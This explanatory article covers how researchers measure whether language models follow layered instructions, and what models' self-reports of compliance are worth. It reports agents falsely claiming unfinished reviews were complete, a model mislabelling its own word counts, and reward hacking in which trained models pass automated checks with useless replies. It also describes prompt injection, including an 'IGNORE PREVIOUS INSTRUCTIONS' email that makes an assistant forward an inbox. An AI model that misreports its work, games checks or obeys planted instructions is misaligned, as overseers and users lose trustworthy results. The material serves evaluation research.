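# Measuring whether language models follow layered instructions, and what their own reports of compliance are worth

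## Layered instructions and four ways to find out whether they were followed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and companies build products on such models by writing instructions in ordinary language. Users of those products type further instructions, and others can arrive in the web pages, emails or files that the model opens. Researchers who study instruction following want to know which of these instructions a model followed, and whether the model's own report of what it did helps them find out.

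A travel company uses a language model to answer customers in a chat window, and instructs it to always reply in English, in under 100 words. A customer asks, in French, for a long reply in French about getting from Lyon to Geneva by train. The model searches the web, and one of the pages it retrieves contains the timetable and, further down, a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend a particular car-hire firm. The model now has instructions from the company, the customer and the web page, and has to write one reply.

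The company's rule sits in the system message. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that this message holds general instructions, safety guidelines, constraints and the list of tools the model may use, and that only the application's developer can write it. The customer's question is a user message. The search result is tool output, which also includes the results of code the model runs and data from outside services. The software around the model attaches these labels, and the model cannot promote a message to another role. Developers intend system-level instructions to persist across interactions, while a user's prompt expresses an immediate want (*Prompt Governance?*, 2026).

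One message can hold several requirements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, count "translate to English; keep it concise" as two instructions. By the same count, the travel company's rule contains two constraints, meaning requirements that can each be checked separately. The customer's message contains a question, a language and a length. The question fits the company's rule, but the language and length conflict with it, since no reply can be wholly in French and wholly in English, or both long and under 100 words.

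The sentence about car hire is an odder case because it may not be an instruction at all. If the customer had asked what the web page recommends, that sentence would be the answer. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this ambiguity with an email that a model retrieves for a user. The email has the same wording in two scenarios. In one it is only information, but in the other it amounts to a directive to share project details that the system message says must stay inside the organisation.

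### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a rule for such collisions. The developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from third parties, such as tool output. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned" with the higher-ranked ones, meaning that it shares their constraints, rules or goals. For example, a bot set up as a car salesman should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but it should keep selling cars if the user says it is now a gardening helper. Requests that are merely unrelated to the developer's purpose, such as asking the car salesman to explain the Navier-Stokes equation, also count as misaligned. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can and refuse only where there is no other way to proceed.

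So a request for a reply in French is harmless in one product and prohibited in another, and you can't tell which from the request alone. For the travel company, the right reply is short, in English, and about trains, and doesn't mention car hire.

To train the model on aligned instructions, the OpenAI team took a compound request ("write a 20 line poem in spanish"), split it into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given had it never seen the lower-ranked text. The second method also provides a precise definition of compliance under conflict, in which deleting the lower-ranked instruction should not change the reply. This definition is strict, and developers of real products may prefer a looser one that allows, for example,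 a sentence explaining to the customer why the answer came back in English.

Developers want this for two kinds of reasons, one of which is security. In a prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction in text that the model will read. Wallace and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that opens a message containing "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" and then forwards the whole inbox to a stranger. They trace this weakness to models that give a developer's text and a stranger's text the same priority, and compare it to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, a problem that computing solved decades ago with levels of access.

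The other reason is reliability. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give answers away, and a pupil who asks for just the answer, "pretty please". The tutor fails at its job if it gives in, even though the pupil isn't attacking the system. Ranking instructions also lets a company make a few rules binding on everyone and leave the rest open to change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's own authority levels this way.

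A fair test of the hierarchy has to include cases where the model should follow the lower-ranked instruction, because a model that never followed such instructions would be immune to injection but nearly useless. After training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hierarchy, Wallace's team found that it followed harmless instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but did worse on harmless questions about the system message and on harmless requests worded to resemble attacks.

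Instruction hierarchies have gained ranks since 2024. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's unchangeable "root" rules at the top, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines that context alone can override. Tool output has no authority by default, but a higher-ranked instruction can give it some, as when a user tells the model to follow the steps on a certain page. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. In OpenAI's current scheme, a system message comes from OpenAI and the travel company would write a developer message, but most academic work still calls the developer's text the system message. The Many-Tier paper argues that even five or six ranks are too few for software agents that take instructions from configuration files, other agents and several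 classes of user. It reports that frontier models got only about 40% of its cases right with up to twelve ranks.

### Four sources of evidence

Suppose the travel company's model has replied. Somebody now wants to know whether it complied, and there are four places to look.

A programmatic check uses code to decide whether a response meets a constraint. Here, a few lines could count the words, run a language detector and search for the name of the car-hire firm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, graded all 3,538 examples of their benchmark with code. In one task, the system message asks for the verbs in a passage while the user message asks for a Spanish translation. The code compares the model's output with the correct list of verbs, so any translation lowers the score. OpenAI built a set of training tasks, IH-Challenge, around constraints that a short script can check, such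 as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", partly because it considers model judges fallible.

A script of that sort cannot check whether the reply answers the customer's question or is courteous. A person can, and an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's response, can up to a point. Either grader usually works from a rubric, a written checklist of yes-or-no criteria. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), human experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each, and OpenAI's o3-mini model judged each criterion separately. A response passes only if it meets every criterion. Conversations that test whether a model follows a system message have nearly ten criteria on average, so passing is hard. A model that met each of ten criteria 95% of the time, independently, would pass about 60% of the time.

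Code and judges that see only the reply can check whether a departure time is correct, but not whether the model opened the timetable or guessed. Checking that requires the tool-call log, the surrounding software's record of the actions an agent took. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used such logs to check agents told to review a set of files. They found that in about half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. Logs establish that a text reached the model, but further evidence is needed to show that the model used it.

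Another way to find out is to ask the model. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which the model, after its main answer, produces a second output that lists each objective the answer should have met and states whether it did. In one example, a user asks for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the opening sentence, as published, has eleven words. In the second output, the model reported that it had failed the word-count objective. It had therefore made a false statement about its own compliance and then a true one in the same exchange.

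Self-reports are attractive because they are easy to collect and can cover requirements that nobody has written a check for. They also come from the system being tested, which is the obvious reason to doubt them. Neither consideration settles how much a given report is worth, so that has to be measured.

### When a report counts as evidence

A report that a model complied is evidence of compliance if the model is more likely to make it after complying than after failing. This is an ordinary principle of inductive reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls it the General Law of Likelihood: evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival exactly when the evidence is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. For self-reports the likelihood ratio is

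P(says "complied" given complied) ÷ P(says "complied" given not complied)

If a model complies 90 times in 100 and always says it did, its reports are right 90% of the time but give no information about whether it complied in a particular case. The probability that it says "complied" is 1 after both successes and failures, so the ratio of these probabilities is 1. A reader who put the chance of compliance at 90% before seeing a report should still put it at 90% afterward.

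Another model also complies 90 times in 100, but it sometimes reports that it failed. It reports "complied" after 81 of its 90 successes and 2 of its 10 failures, and wrongly reports failure after the other nine successes.

| | Always says "complied" | Sometimes admits failure |
|---|---|---|
| Says "complied" after a success | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Says "complied" after a failure | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
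| Share of reports that are right | 90% | 89% |
| Likelihood ratio of "complied" | 1 | 4.5 |
| Chance of compliance, given "complied" | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of compliance, given "did not comply" | never says so | 53% |

The reports from the model with slightly lower accuracy are much more useful. When it reports failure, the chance that it complied drops from 90% to 53%, so a reader with limited time knows which replies to inspect. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which the model complied at all. If the always-positive model is given a harder task and complies in 40 of 100 cases, the accuracy of its reports falls to 40%, even though it reports compliance every time, as before.

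Medicine has long had this problem. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, work through a physical examination for a shoulder injury. The examination is positive in 66% of patients with the injury and 64% of those without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.03. By the rule of thumb they cite, a ratio between 2 and 5 is weak evidence, between 5 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. The candid model in the table has a ratio of 4.5, so it would count as a weak test.

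The denominator of the ratio is called the false-positive rate. If "complied" is the positive result, this is the share of failures that the model reports as successes, which is 100% for the model that always says yes and 20% for the other. The term also applies to a judge or script that lets violations through. A study looking for violations may count a violation as the positive result, which reverses the term's meaning, so each study's definition is worth checking before comparing figures.

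Many reports are graded rather than yes or no, as when a model gives its confidence that it complied on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cut-off on that scale has its own false-positive rate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common summary that avoids choosing a cut-off. The curve plots the share of compliant replies that clear the cut-off against the share of non-compliant replies that do, for every possible cut-off. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes the area under it, for medical tests, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. If three compliant replies have confidence scores of 90, 80 and 60, and two non-compliant replies have 70 and 50, the compliant reply scores higher in five of the six pairings of a compliant reply with a non-compliant one, so the AUROC is 5/6,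 or about 0.83.

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. *%diag_test*, a paper on software for evaluating medical tests, notes that a test also scores 0.5 if it gives everybody the same result, so a model that always claims success scores 0.5 too. AUROC depends only on how the confidence reports are ordered. A model that reported 99% confidence after every success and 98% after every failure would score 1, but anyone who took the 98% at face value would be badly misled.

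To compute any of these figures, a researcher must already know which replies complied, and must know it from a source other than the reports being tested. In practice that source is a script, a judge with a rubric, or a log, each of which is sometimes wrong. If a lenient judge passes a 104-word reply from the travel company's model, the model's truthful report that it exceeded the word limit will count as an error.

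The likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, which is a great advantage when applying a result from one setting to another. But it can still change if the failures are of a different kind. Baeyens and colleagues call this spectrum bias and warn that a test looks better than it is when the study leaves out mild and borderline cases. A model might reliably report that it wrongly answered in French, yet fail to report that it ran four words over the limit. The concern is greatest for self-reports, because researchers can measure them most easily on constraints that a program can already check, but would most like to use them on constraints that no program can check.

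## The case for checking compliance with a program

A short program is the natural way to check which replies met the travel company's 100-word limit. It gives the same count every time, no matter whose model wrote the reply. If the company disputes a result, it can read the code and might find that the program counts "Lyon–Geneva" as one word. It can then change that line of code and regrade every saved reply with little effort.

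Other graders do worse on all of this. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* that human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a model used as a grader may be biased or not good enough. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) argues, without measuring it, that LLM judges struggle most with long lists of constraints, which is also where the models under test fail most. A word counter clearly works as well on the twelfth constraint as on the first.

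Checking responses with code also takes little enough computation to do while a product is running. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let models write several responses to each prompt and counted a success if code found one that passed. The small model Qwen3-4B did better with three attempts than LLaMA-3.3-70B, the best open model in the study, did with one. The travel company could also generate several drafts and send the customer the first one that is in English and short enough.

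### IFEval

Most of this work is based on IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou's team at Google published in 2023. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas, or a reply entirely in lowercase. The team added one to three random constraints to a simple request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand. IHEval, the benchmark of conflicting instructions, builds on IFEval.

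A program can misjudge compliance with even a simple constraint. One prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model might put that sentence in bold, which adds asterisks to the raw text, so a program looking for an exact match would fail it. IFEval therefore has two scores. The strict score applies the check to the response as written. The loose score passes a response if any of eight versions passes the check: the original, and every combination of deleting the asterisks, the first line and the last line.

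The loose score fixes the cake problem but lets some violations through. If the travel company's model writes 104 words, including a six-word greeting on its own first line, the loose check deletes the greeting, counts 98 words and passes the reply. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. The choice made little difference in their tests, where GPT-4 passed 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. Still, somebody had to decide what counts as the response, and the program only applies that decision consistently.

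IFEval also reports results at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints the model met, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it met all of them. On the strict score, GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints but met all the constraints in only 76.9% of prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%.

### Many constraints at once

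The gap between the two levels grows quickly with the number of constraints. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, it meets all k of them with probability p to the power k, as in these examples:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | All of 3 | All of 10 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 45% |

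The type of constraint also matters. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on single constraints. The model always succeeded at avoiding commas, adding a title and putting its response in quotation marks. It met a required number of sentences 73% of the time, a required length in characters 81% of the time, and a required count of a specific character 62% of the time. If failures are independent, the model would always pass a prompt with the first three constraints, but would pass a prompt with the other three only 37% of the time. A prompt-level score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many constraints each prompt had, and of what kind.

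Vasileva tested whether failures on different constraints are independent, using 15 models, 36 types of constraint and about 370,000 checks, all done by code. Each prompt carried between one and twelve constraints. A program discarded combinations that no response could satisfy, which at twelve constraints was about 98% of those drawn. Failures on different constraints were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs. The small correlation came mostly from shared features of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number.

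Each constraint also became harder to meet as more were added. Models met a single constraint about 72% of the time on average, and each additional one cut the success rate per constraint to 92.2% of its previous level. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

These last two figures look inconsistent, because 41% to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over very different models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another never meets any. Their average is 45%, and 45% to the eighth power is about 0.2%. But the first model meets all eight constraints 43% of the time, so the pair's average is over 21%. Raising the per-constraint rate to the eighth power works for a single model but can be far off for a pooled average.

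The best model in the study, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of following every constraint when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Asking models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them correct their own work, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more constraints. Since failures hardly interact, a developer can't do much by reordering the constraints or choosing ones that go well together. Using fewer constraints would help, as would using a model that follows each one more reliably.

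Real system messages can be much longer than this. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and found that none produced a perfect response at 80 rules or more. A model can miss that standard while still following most of the rules. If it followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, it would give a perfect response less than 2% of the time but break only four rules per response on average.

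Eliav also compared rules in the system prompt with the same rules in the user's message. At 160 rules, two models did better with one placement, two did better with the other, and placement made no difference for the fifth. IFEval puts its constraints in the user's message, so its scores may not apply to a developer's instructions.

### New constraints and new wordings

Scores on IFEval are now close to the maximum. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, and some models with only two billion parameters score above 80%. Models may have become good at following precise instructions in general, or only at the 25 types of instruction that IFEval tests.

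To separate these explanations, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts that adds 58 new types of constraint to unreleased requests from real chatbot users. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. When IFBench came out in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored under 50%, far below their scores on IFEval.

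Training experiments support this. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on IFEval prompts and tested it on held-out ones. Its IFEval score rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, but its IFBench score rose only from 26.5% to 32.0%. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained on one range of values for a constraint, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on values outside that range than models trained on those values.

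The travel company's rules are unlikely to match any benchmark's list, so a score on unfamiliar types better predicts how well a model will follow them. But once developers train on IFBench's 58 types, those types will no longer be unfamiliar, and IFBench will have the same weakness as IFEval.

A related objection is that a benchmark tests one wording of each request, while users phrase things in many ways. Dong's team tested nine variants, or "cousins", of each IFEval prompt. Three rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless extra constraint, and three change the task or the constraint slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Under their measure, reliable@10, a model passes a set only if it passes the original and all nine cousins. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure, a relative drop of 18.3% and the smallest among the 46 models.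 The largest was 61.8%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, which went from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Not all of this drop is due to wording. Requiring a model to pass all ten prompts lowers its score, just as putting ten constraints in one prompt does. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, presumably because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. Most of the cousin prompts also change more than the wording. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 90.4% of groups when only the original and its three rephrasings were counted. The equivalent figure was 86.5% for added constraints and 88.7% for altered tasks or constraints.

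Some of the sensitivity is real, though. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though the second limit is easier to meet.

A defender of programmatic checks can accept all this. The study shows that one prompt per constraint is too few, and the remedy is to write more prompts, which is practical only because grading by code costs so little. Dong's team had 46 models answer 5,410 prompts each, for about 250,000 responses in total. The team also found that some of IFEval's original prompts were flawed or ambiguous and had to correct them before starting, which is more awkward for the defender. If a program checks for something different from what its prompt specifies, it will give the same wrong verdict every time.

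### Constraints on part of a response

IFEval and IFBench apply every check to the whole response, but real instructions often apply to only part of it. The travel company might want departure times in a table and a booking reference only in the last paragraph. A program that searches the whole response cannot check whether the reference is in the right place.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask models to write a document that follows a given outline, with each constraint attached to one section. If section 2.1 has to be in German, the code checks only section 2.1 for that. They can also vary density, the number of constraints on one section, while keeping the document the same. For comparison, some of the 784 tasks have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole text.

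LIFT uses programs to check language, letter case, and counts of words and emoji, and an LLM judge to decide whether a section covers what it should. Its score is the weighted share of requirements met, so it resembles IFEval's instruction-level accuracy and is much higher than an all-or-nothing score would be.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
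| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models handle local constraints well, even many at once. On long documents with the densest constraints, GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 and GPT-5 nano scored 0.47. Constraints elsewhere in the document had little effect on how well strong models wrote a given section. But all the large models in the table did worse when constraints applied to the whole response, even though those tasks contain far fewer constraints.

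Some of that drop may come from the tasks themselves. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict, and conflicts seem more likely when every constraint applies to the same text. One of their examples asks for a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" at least three times. A model can do both, but a careful writer might wonder whether the two instructions were meant to go together.

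### Passing the check without answering

The most serious objection is that a response can satisfy every check and still be useless. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, say that a model can pass IFEval with "incoherent nonsense" as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c". They think IFEval's designers chose constraints that were easy to check and lost sight of what they wanted to measure. Mehta's team prefers rubrics written by experts.

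Their example is hypothetical, but similar things happen in practice. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. Three LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 with the judges. Across models, higher constraint scores tended to go with lower ratings.

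One reply is that the program made no mistake, because "No. 0 1 2 3 4" does contain five numbers and the program wasn't written to judge whether the answer was good. Dong and colleagues defend constraint checks on these grounds, as tests of a necessary but not sufficient condition. This is a sound defence of the check, but it doesn't justify using it as the only measure of instruction following. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis does this with IFBench's constraint scores.

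The problem gets worse when developers train models on the checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes responses, code scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the code doesn't check whether a response fulfils the request, the model can learn to neglect the request too. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this in 2025. They gave one of their trained models a maths problem about a flower shop, along with several constraints on keywords and formatting. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did not solve the problem.

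Yoon's team measured the effect of training on the checks in five setups, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

Some constraints make a good answer difficult, so a lower rating alone does not prove reward hacking. Nobody could write an excellent summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed the check both before and after training. The constraints on those prompts allowed a better answer, because the model had given one before training. One user asked what a piece of code does and wanted no word repeated more than five times. The model gave a proper explanation before training and only the word "config" afterwards, and both answers passed.

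Yoon's team traces the failure to a missing term. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) ÷ p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximises the product of the other two terms. The first is the probability that the response meets the constraints, and the code is a proxy for it. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the code doesn't measure. "Config" is very likely to meet the constraints but is an unlikely response to the request.

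Simply adding the second term to the reward backfired, because repetitive text is highly predictable and therefore scores well. One small model's responses more than tripled in length and became worse. The team's correction, CALIF, rewards responses whose probability falls within a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The probabilities of those two answers, given the request alone, set the bottom and top of the range. A response that passes at least one check earns a small bonus if its probability is within the range. It earns only the ordinary reward if its probability is below the range, and nothing if it is above.

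With CALIF, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6% and the quality rating stayed at about 4.6. The model kept answering the request, but less than half of the gain from ordinary training remained. Pyatkin's team had seen a similar trade-off with a different remedy, a second model that scored general quality. This restored most of the lost quality, but IFBench accuracy reached only 30%, compared with 44.6% from training on the checks alone and 25.5% before training. Both results suggest that the models achieved a good part of their benchmark improvement by giving worse answers.

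LIFT addresses the problem by making content part of the score. The same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on two sets of tasks. On IFTrain, the set of checkable constraints that accompanies IFBench, the model's typical response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, while the reward reached its maximum. Responses did not collapse this way on LIFT's own training tasks, where a judge also checks what each section covers, or on a version of those tasks with a format closer to IFTrain's. The second result makes it more likely that the content requirement prevented the collapse.

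This remedy gives up part of the appeal of using code, because LIFT's judge is a language model. In a comparison with human graders, it achieved an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The evidence against the checkers also depends on judges, since language models produced the quality ratings in Yoon's study. Anyone who reads "config" can see what is wrong with it without a judge, but a program that counts repeated words misses the problem.

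## The case for judging compliance against a written checklist

Suppose the travel company's system message also tells the model to be tactful when a journey has gone wrong and to use only the attached refund policy. No short program can recognise tact. A program could check a reply for words from the policy, but it couldn't tell whether the reply also promises something the policy doesn't offer. People who prefer judging replies to checking them with code argue that most real instructions are like these two, so a test limited to what code can check measures the wrong thing.

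Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, give some idea of how common such instructions are. They turned human-written prompts into 1,471 new tasks with 10,003 criteria in total. A program could check only about a fifth of the criteria, and the rest needed a judge. The share would differ for another product, and better programs might check a few more criteria, but a fifth is low enough to support the argument.

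One of their tasks has a system message for a social media assistant called Pixel. The message limits Pixel's knowledge of trends to early 2023 and requires it to admit this, without naming an exact date, when a user asks about anything later. A user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models on the code-graded half of the benchmark, kept the playful tone, suggested hashtags and included an emoji. But it broke the most important rule for this question by presenting its advice as "the absolute latest playbook" without admitting that its knowledge was limited. A program looking for emoji and hashtags would have found both, and the reply was fluent and on topic, unlike the nonsense that can pass a program's checks.

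### From a request to a score

Checklist grading starts by splitting the request into criteria. A judge then reads the request, the reply and the criteria, and gives a verdict on each criterion. The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score.

A customer of the travel company asks for a refund because their train from Lyon arrived 40 minutes late and they missed a connection. The attached policy gives refunds for delays of an hour or more and free rebooking for shorter ones. The model replies: "I'm sorry you missed your connection. Our policy gives refunds for delays of an hour or more, so a 40-minute delay doesn't qualify, but we can rebook you on the next train free of charge. You may also be able to claim compensation from the rail operator under EU law."

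| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply correctly explain that no refund is due? | Yes | The delay was under an hour |
| Does it offer free rebooking? | Yes | The second sentence does |
| Does everything in it about refunds or compensation come from the attached policy? | No | The policy doesn't mention EU law |
| Is it tactful about the missed connection? | Yes | It apologises and doesn't blame the customer |
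| Is it under 100 words? | Yes | It has 50 |

The reply meets four of the five criteria, so it scores 80% if we average the verdicts and fails if it must meet every criterion. These rules correspond to IFEval's instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, and Yoon and colleagues report both when they use AdvancedIF. A company worried about wrong promises to customers would look at the all-or-nothing score, and a developer deciding what to fix would look at the individual verdicts.

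The sentence about EU law may be true, and the customer may be glad of it, so a judge asked only whether the reply was good might well approve. Asking about each instruction separately makes the breach much harder to miss.

Writing the criteria takes judgement too. Mehta and colleagues recommend that each criterion cover the smallest meaningful unit, which is often larger than the smallest possible one. If the travel company replaced its question about tact with "Does the reply contain an apology?", a reply that apologised and then blamed the customer would get credit. They also warn against reading requests too literally. In one of their examples, a user who wants to improve their Spanish is already summarising an economics article in it. A criterion based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

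The checklist writers test each criterion before using it. They grade a reply by hand and check that the judge agrees, then edit the reply so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The writers changed the criterion to specify repeated initial consonant sounds on stressed syllables, and the judge then gave the correct verdict for both the original and edited replies.

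Testing a checklist's criteria won't reveal that one is missing. According to its system message, Pixel always offers at least three tweets to choose from, but none of the six criteria for the hashtag question mentions this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that checklist and presumably left the rule out because the user had asked about hashtags. Another author might have included it and failed the same reply twice. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a partial remedy in a benchmark of legal work. Three judges grade each document criterion by criterion, but a document that passes every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support.

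### Current benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2024 established this approach. FollowBench added constraints to a request one level at a time, and InFoBench broke instructions into yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) introduced ComplexBench, which combined constraints into structures such as sequences and conditional branches.

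AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts include 402 single requests, 736 conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 conversations with a system message. Whoever wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric, to keep the two consistent. He and colleagues kept only prompts that had made a model fail. GPT-5 did best in their tests, averaging 77.9%. It passed 86.9% of the single requests but only 72.8% of the conversations with a system message. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 at 85.0%.

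ComplexConstraints, the benchmark from Mehta's team, has 75 public prompts and 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt. The prompts resemble office work, such as scheduling and editing documents. Some requirements apply only under certain conditions, and others are unstated. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, fully passing 40.4% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 4.9%.

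All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences, which helps explain the startling gap between these neighbouring versions. If failures were independent and every prompt had 21 criteria, GPT-5.5 would need to meet about 96% of criteria to get its score, and GPT-5.4 about 87%. With so few prompts, a score near 40% also has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The top seven models are within seven points of each other, so their order is far from certain.

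ComplexIF grades the same 14 models both ways. Xu's team built conversations in which requirements arrive at different turns, and kept a task only if a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. In one half, a program checks one to three of IFBench's constraints. In the other, each task has a checklist with a median of six criteria. A task passes only if the final reply meets every requirement. This table shows the share of tasks that each of five models passed. The last three columns show the results when different judges graded the same responses.

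| Model | Program | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 67.6% | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8% | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led the program-checked half, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the checklist half with an average of 76.5% across the judges. On average, models met 90.6% of the checklist criteria but only 37.5% of the program-checked constraints. A company relying on the programs alone would therefore think models follow ordinary instructions poorly. It would still be roughly right about which models are better, because the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The case for checklists is stronger for learning how a model fails than for just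 choosing one.

Claude Opus 4.6's lead may be due to how the tasks were selected. Opus wrote the tasks and checklists in the judged half, and a task was kept only if Opus could pass it. Lenient marking of its own work doesn't explain the lead, because the other two judges also ranked it first.

The three benchmarks are also less independent than they look. Mehta's team works at Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers. Surge's annotators also wrote AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics, and ComplexIF's checklists are adapted from those. If Surge's idea of a good criterion is flawed, all three benchmarks may share the flaw.

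Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 8.7. GPT-5.5 gave 13 of the models their lowest score, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of them their highest. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its predecessor by 1.8 points. A company that required a 75% pass rate would accept Gemini 3.1 Pro under one judge and reject it under the other two. But the judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97, so Xu and colleagues advise comparing models under the same judge and giving little weight to the absolute score.

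The agreement is weaker for single verdicts. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the criteria they graded, but since about nine in ten criteria pass under any judge, they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64. The rankings hold up because errors largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular reply complied.

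### How often the judges are wrong

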